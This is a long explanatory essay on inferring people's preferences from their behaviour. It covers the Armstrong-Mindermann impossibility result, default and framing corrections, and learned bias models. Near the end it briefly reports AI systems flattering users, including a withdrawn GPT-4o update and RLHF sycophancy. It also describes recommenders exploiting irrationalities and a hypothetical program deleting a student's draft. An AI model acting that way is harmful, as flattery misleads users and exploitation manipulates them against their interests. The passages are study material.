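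When two theories make identical predictions, it usually doesn't matter which one we use. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post by one of the paper's authors, imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish the two theories, but an engineer could use either to build the same satellite. The choice between theories of someone's preferences does matter, because other people act on what they think that person wants. If the canteen manager wants to save Maya time by ordering for her on days when the server would have asked, he should bring salad on the fourth account and chips on the fifth.

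### What a wrong account can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage by regret, the gap between the best result available and the result of what someone actually did:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^* - V_R^{\pi}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy of whoever is acting on Maya's behalf, $V_R^{\pi}$ is the total reward she can expect from it, and $V_R^*$ is the most that any policy could give her. If the manager orders salad and her true reward is −1 for salad and 1 for chips, his regret is 2, which is the worst possible. If he tosses a coin instead, his expected regret is at most 1. He can't guarantee anything lower, because if he is more likely to order one food than the other, it may be the one she hates.

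Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2017. For any policy, there is a reward function under which the policy's regret is at least half of the worst possible. So if the manager can't rule out any reward function, no policy can guarantee him less regret than flipping a coin does.

Serious mistakes can arise in ordinary situations. A commenter on the post about angels gives the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee. She may want it, or she may wish she drank less but be unable to wake up without it. A helper who believed the second explanation would try to get her to drink less. People who try heroin often go on to behave as if they want it, so by the same reasoning a helper could conclude that everyone wants heroin and that people who avoid it are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a program might show people manipulative adverts, record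 that they buy the product, and infer that they like it.

This ambiguity matters less to someone who only wants to imitate a person. In the published reviews of the paper's 2018 version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer noted that existing methods perform well enough even when they don't recover the true reward. A program that copies Maya will order the lunches she would have ordered, whichever account of her preferences and biases it uses. But the accounts lead to different choices when somebody tries to do better for her than she does for herself.

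### Why choosing the simplest account doesn't help

Scientists often face a version of this problem. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and scientists choose a simple one. This preference for simplicity is called Occam's razor, and one might hope it would rule out the perverse and indifferent Mayas.

To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because the program would have to contain nearly the whole list.

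Write $K$ for this length and take any planner and reward function that fit a person's behaviour. A program that produces the pair can also produce the behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward function. That takes only a little extra code, say $c$ bits, so

$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c.$$

It is just as easy to go from the behaviour to one of the odd accounts. For the indifferent account, add "ignore the rewards and do this". For the rational one, give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and add "take the action with the highest reward". For the perverse one, put in a couple of minus signs. Each of these also takes only a little code, so

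$$K(\text{odd account}) \le K(\pi) + c \le K(p, R) + 2c.$$

This holds for every pair that fits, including the simplest, so the three odd accounts are always nearly as simple as the simplest account.

A similar argument covers the last two rows of Maya's table. Anyone with a sensible account of a person can reverse all the rewards and make the planner pursue the opposite of the rewards it is given. The new account produces the same behaviour with a barely longer program, but it implies that the person hates everything she seemed to love.

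The result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true account of a human and every other account takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as applying a planner or adding a minus sign take little code. This assumption is easy to accept, although there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

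Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent account, because its program only runs the person's policy and so takes no extra time. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would rule out the three odd accounts, but not one in which the person is indifferent in half of all situations and rational in the rest.

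### Whether the true account is more complex

An account can be nearly as simple as the simplest one and still be much less probable. Under the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves an account's probability, so an account 20 bits longer is about a million times less probable. If the sensible account of a human were the shortest by 20 bits, Occam's razor would favour it over the three odd ones. One of the NeurIPS reviewers raised the related worry that if $c$ is large, an enormous number of accounts would count as being among the simplest.

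Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also argue that a sensible account is probably much more complex than the odd ones. They call this a conjecture, and their arguments for it are mostly informal. A sensible account has to specify how much each bias distorts each choice. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, so the account must specify how much of each price is a mistake. The rational and indifferent accounts need no such details, because they treat no choice as a mistake.

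They add that people's judgments about rationality vary. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Settling such questions seems to require information that isn't in the behaviour. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

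None of this quite establishes the conjecture. A sensible account could be very complex and still be the shortest description of what a person does. If people's behaviour comes from something like preferences and habits of reasoning, a program that imitated those might be shorter than one that did without them. The odd accounts would then have to contain that program plus a few extra lines. A reviewer who at first found the assumption poorly justified was later persuaded by the authors' explanation, but the assumption remains the weakest step in the argument.

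Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity does little to rule out the reversed account. Programs that maximise a reward are not noticeably longer or shorter than programs that minimise a penalty. If the shortest description of Maya's behaviour contained a number that was high for salad and low for chips, someone would still have to decide whether it measured how much she liked each food or how much she disliked it.

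### Patient people who look impatient

Nobody seriously believes that Maya is trying to make herself miserable, but the same problem can arise between two believable accounts. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) describe people who care about next year exactly as much as today but can't foresee it clearly.

Suppose a driver notices a pothole in the distance. Swerving now would lower her utility by 2 and hitting the hole would lower it by 4, but hitting most potholes would lower it by only about 1. What she sees from so far away is mostly noise, and the noise has nine times the variance of the losses from different potholes, so she should give what she sees a weight of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. On average she will estimate the loss at 1 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 1.3, so she stays on course and hits the hole. We wouldn't explain this by saying that she didn't care about a future impact.

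This is the shrinkage that makes people's estimates lean towards the usual value, applied to time. Suppose that imagining an event a day further away always adds the same amount of noise, and that events of this kind are worth nothing on average, because good and bad ones are equally common. The weight on an event $t$ days away is then

$$D(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha t},$$

where $\alpha$ is the variance of one day's noise divided by the variance of the events themselves. This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting, although the person doesn't discount at all.

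She can therefore also reverse her choices, as a hyperbolic discounter does. If she chooses a month ahead between a treat and a slightly better one that comes a day later, she will usually pick the better one. When the first treat is in front of her, she knows exactly what it is worth but tends to underestimate tomorrow's, so she usually takes the first. Gabaix and Laibson show that a "confused social scientist" who fitted a standard model to her choices would measure $D(t)$ accurately but mistake it for impatience.

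But she would not pay anyone to hold her to her original plan, because she knows more on the day than she did a month earlier and has no reason to stop herself from changing her mind. A sophisticated person with present bias does have a reason, because she expects to give in to temptation. Offering a commitment, such as a savings account that allows no withdrawals before Christmas, could therefore help distinguish the two.

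It won't identify a naive person with present bias, who turns down the savings account because she doesn't expect to be tempted. Gabaix and Laibson prove that under their assumptions her choices look the same as those of someone with noisy foresight. To separate them, an observer has to see what happens as they learn:

| | Noisy foresight | Naive present bias | Sophisticated present bias |
|---|---|---|---|
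| Looks impatient and reverses choices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wants commitment at first | No | No | Yes |
| With experience | Becomes more patient, still wants no commitment | Stays impatient, starts to want commitment | Stays impatient, still wants commitment |

A fifty-year-old who keeps playing computer chess when he means to work may eventually delete the app, as we would expect if he had present bias and had finally noticed it. By contrast, Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Alex Imas, Michael Kuhn and Vera Mironova in which people divided unpleasant work between now and later. Those who had an hour to think about it first chose more patiently, as we would expect if they had trouble picturing the future. Similarly, monkeys act as though a reward loses 10% of its value every second in an abstract task on a screen, but they are much more patient when the same choice looks like foraging.

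The two accounts also call for different kinds of help. Telling older American workers how much waiting would increase their pensions reduced early retirement by four percentage points a year later. Such information helps people who can't foresee the consequences of their choices, but those who foresee them clearly and give in anyway may be better off with a deadline or a locked account. Gabaix and Laibson think noisy foresight exists alongside present bias, so many people probably need both kinds of help.

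This success doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. Watching people learn can separate noisy foresight from present bias because only two kinds of account are being compared, and each makes definite predictions. The method also assumes that an hour's thought helps people see what they wanted all along. A critic could insist that the hour changed what they wanted, and their behaviour before and after would be the same either way.

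### Interpreting a stranger

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked how anyone could understand a person whose language and beliefs were both unknown. W. V. Quine posed a version in 1960, and Donald Davidson and David Lewis each published a paper called *Radical Interpretation*, in 1973 and 1974 respectively. Suppose a stranger utters the same sentence whenever it rains. She could be correctly saying "it's raining", but she could also be saying "it's sunny" and be wrong every time.

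Davidson's answer was the principle of charity. The interpreter should assume that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true and reasonably coherent by the interpreter's own standards, and then work out what her words must mean.

Lewis's version is closer to the problem of planners and rewards. He asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means if we knew every physical fact about him. One of his principles was that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. This principle alone doesn't settle what Karl believes and wants. If he opens an umbrella when it rains, he may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep rain off, or he may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract rain. Both explanations give him a good reason to open it. Lewis therefore also required Karl's beliefs and desires to be reasonable for someone with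 his history.

Lewis was more optimistic than Armstrong and Mindermann about how far such principles could go. He thought that if the principles ever allowed two very different and equally good accounts of Karl, that would only show that we hadn't found all of them yet. But he agreed that we can't interpret the physical facts without such principles.

Davidson thought charity was more than a useful working assumption. If we can't make sense of a creature as mostly reasonable, we have no grounds for thinking it has beliefs or desires at all. On this view, a woman who takes salad whenever someone asks her, and eats it cheerfully, is the kind of person we mean when we say that somebody likes salad, so the perverse Maya isn't a hidden possibility that we have failed to rule out.

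This is a good reply to the perverse and indifferent accounts, but it is less useful for identifying biases. The most charitable reading is that Maya is rational and her tastes change whenever the server stops asking. To say that the default misleads her, we have to read some of her choices less charitably than others, and we can't tell which ones just by assuming that she is "mostly reasonable".

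### Agreement, speech and brains

An obvious objection is that people separate preferences from biases every day. We can usually tell whether a friend has made a mistake or got what she wanted, and other friends tend to agree with us. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their theorem applies to people as much as to machines. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. They call these normative assumptions, because observed behaviour can't supply them. Our agreement is good evidence that we share such assumptions, though it doesn't show that they are correct.

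Asking people what they want does not solve the problem, because their answers are also behaviour, and each account in the table can be extended to cover them. Suppose Maya says that she would rather have had salad. On the rational account, she enjoyed her chips and wants to sound healthy. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, gives the example of a dishonest politician. We can learn something about him from his speeches, but it isn't what he claims. To treat Maya's remark as evidence of her tastes, we have to assume that she is sincere and knows what she likes, which is usually reasonable but is also a normative assumption.

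Examining how people reach their decisions is more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has an excellent hand and Bob is betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have decided from his confidence that he will. Her call fits both explanations, but if Alice were a computer program, we could tell them apart by reading the code. If it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants the money, but if it estimates them from Bob's confidence and calls when they are bad, she wants Bob to win.

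This depends on the labels in the code being accurate, and brains have no labels. A neuroscientist who finds a group of cells that are active before Alice calls still has to decide whether they represent hope of winning or fear of it. She could see what the cells do when Alice gets something she wants, but only if she already knows some of what Alice wants. Brain scans can therefore extend a few secure judgments about preferences to new cases, but they can't supply those initial judgments.

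### How much has to be assumed

Two assumptions are enough to infer which food Maya prefers. If her taste in food doesn't depend on what the server says, and she chooses well when he asks her, then she likes salad better. If instead she chooses well when nobody puts her on the spot, and being asked makes her say what sounds healthy, then she likes chips better. The two pairs are equally short and fit the same lunches.

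Machine-learning researchers now often say openly that they need assumptions of this kind. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) write that approximating a person's reward function requires assuming a model of human preferences, "implicitly or explicitly". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result as a reason demonstrations alone generally can't identify rewards reliably.

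Psychology seems the natural place to look for the missing assumptions about people in general, since it has catalogued dozens of biases and measured many of them. Armstrong thinks this might work. In his proposal, a programmer labels a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". If these are enough for a program to grasp roughly what a preference is, it can then get the remaining assumptions by reading the psychology literature, novels and encyclopaedias as we do, as information about what people want and where they go wrong.

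In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, examples of biases don't generalise. Suppose one diner will pay more for a bottle of wine after seeing a large number on the wall, and another will pay more if the same wine is served in a thin glass. Most of us would call the first a bias and the second a taste, but in both cases a detail of the setting raises what the diner will pay, so the two look almost alike from outside. They also resemble each other much more than either resembles hindsight bias, the feeling of having known all along what would happen. If biases have so little in common, a program trained on a few of them might sort new cases badly. More computing power wouldn't help, because the problem would be missing labels rather than difficult computation.

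Armstrong doesn't say which scenario is more likely. The optimistic one seems more plausible for mistakes that nearly everyone recognises, such as letting a wheel of fortune influence an estimate. People could label those without much argument, and similar cases would be easy to spot. The optimistic scenario is less plausible for choices about risk, where some people see a mistake and others see a reasonable preference for certainty. A programmer who wanted labels for those choices would first have to decide whom to ask.

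## Methods for correcting preference estimates for bias

Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, any method for correcting an estimate of someone's preferences has to assume something that behaviour alone can't establish. One of the easiest assumptions to accept is that a particular detail of the situation, such as which dish a canteen serves by default, doesn't affect what people want.

### Reversing the default

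With chips as the default, Maya had salad on only about 34% of days, although she prefers it by $d = 0.85$, because the default pulled her towards chips with a strength of 1.5. Suppose the canteen now makes salad the default, and this pulls her towards salad just as strongly. She will have salad on about 91% of days:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.85 + 1.5)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2.35}} \approx 0.91.$$

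An observer who has seen both arrangements can recover her taste without knowing the size of the pull. Call the pull $b$. The natural logarithm of the odds that she has salad is $d - b$ when chips are the default and $d + b$ when salad is, so the average of the two is $d$:

$$\frac{-0.65 + 2.35}{2} = 0.85.$$

Half the difference between the two logarithms is 1.5, which is the pull. The observer has to average the logarithms, not the percentages, because the same pull moves a percentage less when it is already close to 100%. Averaging 34% and 91% gives about 63%, which would put $d$ too low, at 0.52.

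The calculation fails if the default affects choices more in one direction than in the other. For example, Maya might find it more awkward to send back hot chips than a bowl of lettuce.

| Pull towards chips | Pull towards salad | Log-odds of salad, chips as default | Log-odds of salad, salad as default | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.65 | 2.35 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.65 | 1.35 | 0.35 |
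| 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.65 | 1.35 | −0.15 |

The average is wrong by half the difference between the two pulls. In the second row the observer underestimates how much she likes salad, and in the third he concludes that she prefers chips. He can't detect the problem from her lunches, because he has two percentages and three unknowns: her taste and a pull in each direction. Days when the server asks her which she wants would give him a third percentage, but that helps only if being asked doesn't pull her either way.

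### Many people, each seen once

Most records show each person under only one default. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work out what an observer can still learn about a population. They call an irrelevant detail such as the default a "frame", and they make four assumptions:

1. The frame doesn't affect which option a person prefers.
2. The frame a person meets has nothing to do with their preferences, as when an experimenter assigns frames at random.
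3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers it.
4. The frame never pushes anyone the wrong way, so nobody picks an option only when it isn't the default.

Suppose 40% of an internet company's customers let it use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. The 40% went against the default, so by the last two assumptions they want to share their data. Under the other rule, 35% refused although the default was to share, so they want privacy. Together these groups make up 75% of customers, and 40/75, or 53%, of them want to share. In general, if a share $Y_0$ of people choose an option when it isn't the default and $Y_1$ choose it when it is, then among those whose choice doesn't depend on the default, the share who prefer it is

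$$\frac{Y_0}{Y_0 + (1 - Y_1)}.$$

This doesn't require the default to affect choices equally in both directions, but it doesn't show what the remaining 25% of customers prefer, because they accept whatever the default is. All or none of them might want to share, so the proportion of all customers who want to share is between 40% and 65%.

Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998 new employees had to sign up for its pension plan, and afterwards the firm enrolled them unless they objected. Enrolment rose from 49.1% to 85.9%. By the same arithmetic, 63.2% of employees would have made the same choice under either rule, and 77.7% of these wanted to be in the plan. The conclusion about all employees depends on what one assumes about the rest:

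| Assumptions | Share of all employees who want to enrol |
|---|---|
| The first three only | 35.0% or more |
| All four | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| All four, and people who follow the default are no keener on the plan than other people | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| All four, and people who follow the default want the same as other people of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| All four, and among similar people, those who follow the default are the ones with least at stake | 69.2% |

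People who follow the default probably don't want the same things as everyone else, because groups with fewer default-followers also tended to be keener on the plan. The last two rows use different explanations of why people follow defaults, and the enrolment figures don't show which is right. But their estimates differ by only about six points, and both give a large majority for the plan. Goldin and Reck also found that employees who were likely to leave within two years more often preferred to stay out. This is reassuring, because people who left that early lost the employer's contributions and so had less reason to enrol.

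The fourth assumption matters more than it seems to, because without it a majority can choose an option under every frame even when most people prefer the alternative. Suppose that of 100 people, 10 always choose a certain option, 45 always accept the default and 45 always reject the default. If the option is the default, the 10 and the 45 who accept defaults choose it. If it isn't, the 10 and the 45 who reject defaults choose it. Either way 55 people choose the option, even if the other 90 would all be happier without it.

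The third assumption fails when a second bias affects choices under both frames. An employee might refuse to join under either rule because of present bias, and the method would count this as a preference for staying out. The first assumption would fail if employees took the default as advice from their employer. Goldin and Reck doubt that this happened. If employees had thought the firm was recommending the default contribution rate, those it had not enrolled automatically would probably have moved their contributions towards that rate, but they didn't.

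To learn more about people who follow the default, a researcher can make it easier to choose actively, for example by simplifying the forms or giving people more time. Suppose simpler forms raise the proportion of customers who share their data when the default is not to share from 40% to 45%, and the proportion who refuse when the default is to share from 35% to 50%. Another 20% of customers now choose for themselves, and a quarter of them want to share, compared with 53% of those who were already choosing for themselves. An observer who assumed that the two groups were alike would have greatly overestimated how many of the newly active customers want to share. The method works only if simpler forms change how people choose but not what they want, and it doesn't reveal the preferences of customers who follow the default even when the forms are simple.

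### Giving some choices more weight

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule for ranking a person's options without guessing. One option counts as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If Maya always takes salad when salad is the default and always takes chips when chips are the default, the rule doesn't rank one above the other. If she would always take either over liver, the rule ranks both above liver.

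The rule is cautious, but Goldin and Reck point out that it requires seeing the same person under several frames, which is rare, and that it doesn't identify the preferences of people whose choices depend on the frame. In the pension example, these people are about 37% of employees, and the firm's choice of default affects them most.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the observer discard some choices as unreliable, which they call a refinement. If a man picked a jar of jam because he misread the label, we learn little from his choice about which jam he prefers. Once the observer ignores such choices, the remaining ones may be consistent with each other. It is difficult to justify ignoring some choices and not others. The least controversial reason for ignoring a choice is that the person lacked information.

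Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft used this idea in 2009 to study American sales taxes, which shops usually add at the till. A dollar of tax costs a shopper as much as a dollar added to the price, but in their two studies shoppers were only 35% and 6% as attentive to the tax as to the price. To see what shoppers would do if they noticed the tax, the researchers added labels to supermarket shelves showing the price with tax included.

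In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) measured how much individual people changed the value they put on a product after receiving information. They studied compact fluorescent light bulbs, which cost more to make than traditional bulbs but last about eight times as long and use a quarter of the electricity. In 2010, Americans had them in only 28% of the sockets where they would fit. People might have disliked the bulbs, or they might not have known how much money they could save.

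The 1,533 participants came from a panel designed to represent the American population. Most first made 15 choices between one fluorescent bulb and four traditional ones, at different prices. Some participants then learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with traditional bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one, including electricity. To make sure they took this in, they heard the text read aloud, saw a graph and had to work out the difference in cost. The control group instead read about bulb sales and the number of bulbs in use. Everyone then made 15 choices. One choice was picked at random and carried out, so participants received the bulbs they had chosen and kept whatever remained of a $10 budget.

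Before receiving the information, people were willing to pay $2.90 more on average for the fluorescent bulb than for the traditional ones. The information raised this premium by $2.30. When the two packages cost the same, 77% of informed participants chose the fluorescent bulb, about 12 percentage points more than in the control group. An observer who relied on uninformed choices would therefore have underestimated how much people value these bulbs.

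Ignorance didn't explain all of the resistance to fluorescent bulbs. Nearly a quarter of informed participants still preferred traditional bulbs at the same price, and some would have paid considerably more for them, possibly because fluorescent bulbs contain mercury and take time to warm up. Allcott and Taubinsky calculate that a subsidy of about $3 for fluorescent bulbs would make consumers better off, while a ban on traditional bulbs would do more harm to the people who really prefer them than good to the others. The calculation leaves out pollution and any biases that the information didn't remove.

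Their experiment also shows why it helps to observe the same people before and after they receive information. An observer who knew only how many people bought each bulb could calculate the price cut that would have had the same effect as the information, which is $0.94 just below equal prices. But people who had initially valued the two packages about equally raised their valuation of the fluorescent bulb by $2.11. Purchase counts show only whether someone switched, so they can't distinguish a $5 rise in someone's valuation from a $1 rise.

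All of this depends on treating the informed choice as the correct one. Allcott and Taubinsky assume that the information is a "pure nudge", meaning that it corrects every false belief about costs, makes people pay full attention to them, and has no other effect. They describe this assumption as perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. For example, participants might have chosen the fluorescent bulb to please the experimenters. To check, the researchers also told some participants about the bulb's mercury and warm-up time, which would make it harder to guess what the experimenters wanted. The information had about the same effect.

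In a second experiment, at a large home-improvement retailer, the information had no statistically significant effect on what people bought. It probably raised the share of fluorescent bulbs by no more than about five percentage points. Shoppers may already have known about the savings from the displays, in which case their ordinary purchases were a better guide to their preferences than the online choices had been. Or they may have been too distracted to take the information in, in which case the purchases of shoppers who received it were no better a guide than the others.

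### Learning the bias from examples

The methods so far require the observer to know in advance which detail is irrelevant or which choices are well informed, but for many biases nobody knows this. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* tests whether a program can infer a bias by learning the planner from examples of behaviour.

Rohin Shah and his colleagues simulated agents with different biases moving around small maps, where some squares were worth visiting and others were worth avoiding. Some agents were naive or sophisticated about present bias, as Alice and Beth were. Others looked only a few steps ahead, or overestimated or underestimated the chance that a move would go as planned. The researchers also included an unbiased agent and a noisy version of each agent, for a total of 12. For each agent, the program had 8,000 examples of behaviour on different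 maps.

The program modeled the planner with a neural network that predicted the agent's moves from a map and a reward function. The program could then adjust the network to fit known rewards, or adjust the rewards to fit a known network. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out doing both from scratch, so the researchers tried two additional assumptions. In one method, they gave the program the true rewards for 7,000 of the maps, from which it learned the planner, and had it infer the rewards for the other 1,000. In the other, they gave it no rewards, but started with the network as a copy of an unbiased planner and let it adjust. Both methods also assumed that the agent plans in the same way on every map.

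To score each method, the researchers planned a route using the inferred rewards and measured how much of the best possible true reward it collected:

| Simulated agent | Network, assumes no bias or noise | Network, assumes only noise | Learns planner from known rewards | Learns planner, starting from an unbiased one | Exact planner, assumes no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
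| Naive present bias | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Noise only | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| Naive present bias and noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Average of all 12 agents | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But Shah and colleagues concluded that this benefit was much smaller than the harm done by using a neural network, which only approximates a planner. When they replaced the network with an exact planner that assumed no bias, they did better on unbiased agents and even on the naive agent, which is biased. One likely reason is that a biased agent often still reaches the square it likes best and stays there, which is enough to reveal its preference.

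The exact planner did much worse when the agents were noisy. It collected only 8.7% of the possible reward for the agent whose only bias was noise, presumably because it treated stray steps as deliberate. Real people are noisy, so the case for learning the planner is somewhat stronger than that conclusion suggests. An exact planner that allowed for noise might do better than both the exact planner tested and the learned one, but the researchers did not report one.

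When the program had neither known rewards nor an unbiased planner to start from, it learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted, and the rewards it inferred were worth only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet this version was the best at predicting the unbiased agent's moves on rearranged maps. It got 72.4% of them right, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from an unbiased planner.

Observers cannot yet apply these results to people. Nobody can watch one person plan 8,000 similar journeys, and people probably don't have the same biases in every kind of task. Learning a planner from known rewards also requires knowing what the person wants in thousands of cases. As a compromise, Shah and colleagues suggest that researchers build some of what psychologists know about human biases into the program and let it learn the rest.

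### Assuming that people use their attention well

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, try a compromise of this kind. They start from resource rationality and assume that a driver notices only some of the objects on the road, but tends to notice the ones that matter. The driver then plans as though the others weren't there. If $C$ is the set of objects that the driver notices, it is worth

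$$V(C) - |C|,$$

where $V(C)$ is how well the resulting plan would turn out on the real road and $|C|$ is the number of objects in the set.

Suppose a driver wants to overtake a car while another car is in the passing lane and a third is parked by the roadside. If she notices only the car ahead, her plan is worth 60 points on average, because she may hit the car in the passing lane. If she notices both moving cars, her plan is worth 95, and noticing the parked car as well doesn't improve it. Subtracting one point for each car she notices leaves 59, 93 and 92, so she does best to ignore the parked car.

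Drivers also have habits of attention. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice everywhere, and someone from southern California may overlook it. The model adds these habits as a term $H(C)$ and uses the softmax formula to say how probable each set is:

$$P(C) \propto e^{V(C) - |C| + H(C)}.$$

The observer sees only where the car goes, and looks for the habits that make its route most probable.

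Banerjee and colleagues first tested this on a simple grid with icy patches, traffic cones and parked cars. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and could usually recover how much each one attended to ice or cones. Habits of attending to parked cars were harder to recover. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that most drivers noticed the cars whatever their habits, so those habits had little effect on the route.

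They also showed how a standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, goes wrong. They simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice, then used the method to explain his route. The method assumed that he had seen the ice, so it could explain his driving over it only by assigning a reward to driving on ice or by treating his moves as random. Even the best combination of the two produced a driver who was more erratic than the original, sometimes failed to reach his destination, and favoured one of two icy patches that the original had crossed about equally often.

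The last experiment used ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real traffic recordings. In each scene, a simulated driver controlled one car and the others followed their recorded paths. The simulated driver could attend to only one other vehicle and had three habits that depended on how that vehicle was moving. With 80 trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving, the method recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers reasonably well.

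The traffic was real, but the drivers whose habits the method recovered were simulated and made decisions exactly as the method assumed. The test therefore shows that the calculation works, not that people drive this way. The researchers also told the program what the drivers wanted. Inferring habits when the goals are known is the easier half of the problem, since an observer who knows that a driver wants to arrive safely can tell that driving over ice was a mistake. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring goals and habits together to future work.

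Using resource rationality as a starting point makes the problem smaller, because the observer can treat some explanations as unlikely before seeing any behaviour. But it assumes that the observer knows how much effort attention takes, which is often a guess, and that people are fairly good at deciding what to notice, which is only partly true. If people use their attention less well than the model assumes, the observer will mistake carelessness for indifference. Someone who never reads the letters about his pension may seem to care little about his old age, when he may not realise how much the letters matter.

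### When the model of behaviour is wrong

Correcting for the wrong bias can also make an estimate worse. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who begins a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. He underestimated how long the work would take. An observer who attributed his behaviour to present bias might conclude that he enjoys writing late at night. A program acting on that conclusion might delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

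Since no model of human behaviour is exactly right, it matters how much error an inference can tolerate. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) report mathematical results for three standard models. The model in which people always take the best action is very sensitive to error, the softmax model tolerates at least moderate error, and the model in which people act as randomly as they can while still doing well is somewhere in between.

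Maya's lunches give an idea of why softmax is more forgiving. Suppose the server asks what she wants and she takes salad on 70% of days. An observer who uses softmax but is wrong about how reliably she picks the food she likes will misjudge how *much* she prefers salad, but will still rank it first. If he instead assumes that she always picks the better food, he can't explain the days when she has chips. But softmax doesn't tolerate every error, as we saw with the default.

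All three models give wrong estimates of people's preferences if they are wrong about how people discount the future. Suppose a woman takes a treat worth 3 to her today instead of one worth 5 next week, because she halves the value of anything a week away. If an observer thinks she takes off only 10%, he will conclude that the second treat is worth less than 3.4 to her, since she would otherwise have waited. This is a serious practical problem because researchers often choose the discount rate fairly arbitrarily.

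The models also aren't robust to mistakes about how actions lead to outcomes. For example, the driver who overlooks ice disagrees with the observer about what will happen if he drives straight on. Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data, so watching for longer won't help. But they count an inference as successful only if it preserves the ranking of all possible ways of behaving or, in a weaker version, picks out the same best ones. An inference can fail both tests and still be close enough to be useful. Their results show which assumptions need checking, but not how much harm a small mistake would do.

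Language models may add mistakes of their own when people use them to interpret behaviour. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are* (Ryan Liu et al., 2025) compared several models' predictions with people's real choices between gambles. When the models reasoned step by step, they predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher average payoff more often than they did. People also tend to assume that others are rational, and the models' conclusions about what someone wanted were similar to those of human judges. A language model and a human judge may therefore agree because they make the same mistake. The study used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and newer ones may behave differently.

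### Machines that learn from biased judgments

Developers also train language models on people's judgments, usually by asking people which of two answers is better and rewarding the model for producing the kind they prefer. If the judgments are biased, the model learns to satisfy the bias. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistaken opinion over a correct answer.

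OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought these ratings could favour agreeable answers, and that the new signal had weakened an older one that limited flattery. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not have helped, just as watching Maya for longer does not correct for the default.

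Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a system that learns from behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for their preferences and then work to satisfy them. They add that it could also learn the irrationalities for what they are and exploit them. To illustrate this, they simulated a service that recommends one video a day from 1,000 new ones and tries to get the user to watch to the end. Five features of each video, such as its genre and story, matter to what the user likes. Another five, such as cliffhangers, keep people watching without giving them anything they value. The probability that the user finishes the video is

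$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2},$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and $\Delta_p$ is the distance between the video's tricks and the ones that work on that user. The value of watching is $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$, and the value of doing something else is zero.

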